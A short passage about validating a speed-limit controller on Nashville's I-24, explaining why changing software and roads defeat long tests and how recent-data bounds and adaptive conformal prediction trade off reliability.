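The controller and the road also change, and neither would stay the same long enough for a 120-year test. The I-24 software had gone through 16 releases by December 2024. Not all of them changed the speed-limit policy, but each one that did started a new record. Tennessee also plans toll lanes on I-24 southeast of Nashville, and reached commercial close on the project on 30 September 2026, according to The Duck 93.9 FM's *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes*.

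Engineers can limit the data to recent days, but this weakens the bound. Fifty peak periods without a violation show only that the daily violation rate is at most about 6%. Another option is adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after a miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Over a long period, the share of misses settles at the chosen rate even if traffic keeps changing. But this controls only the average, so misses could still cluster in the weeks after a change or fall on a day when a town has to evacuate.
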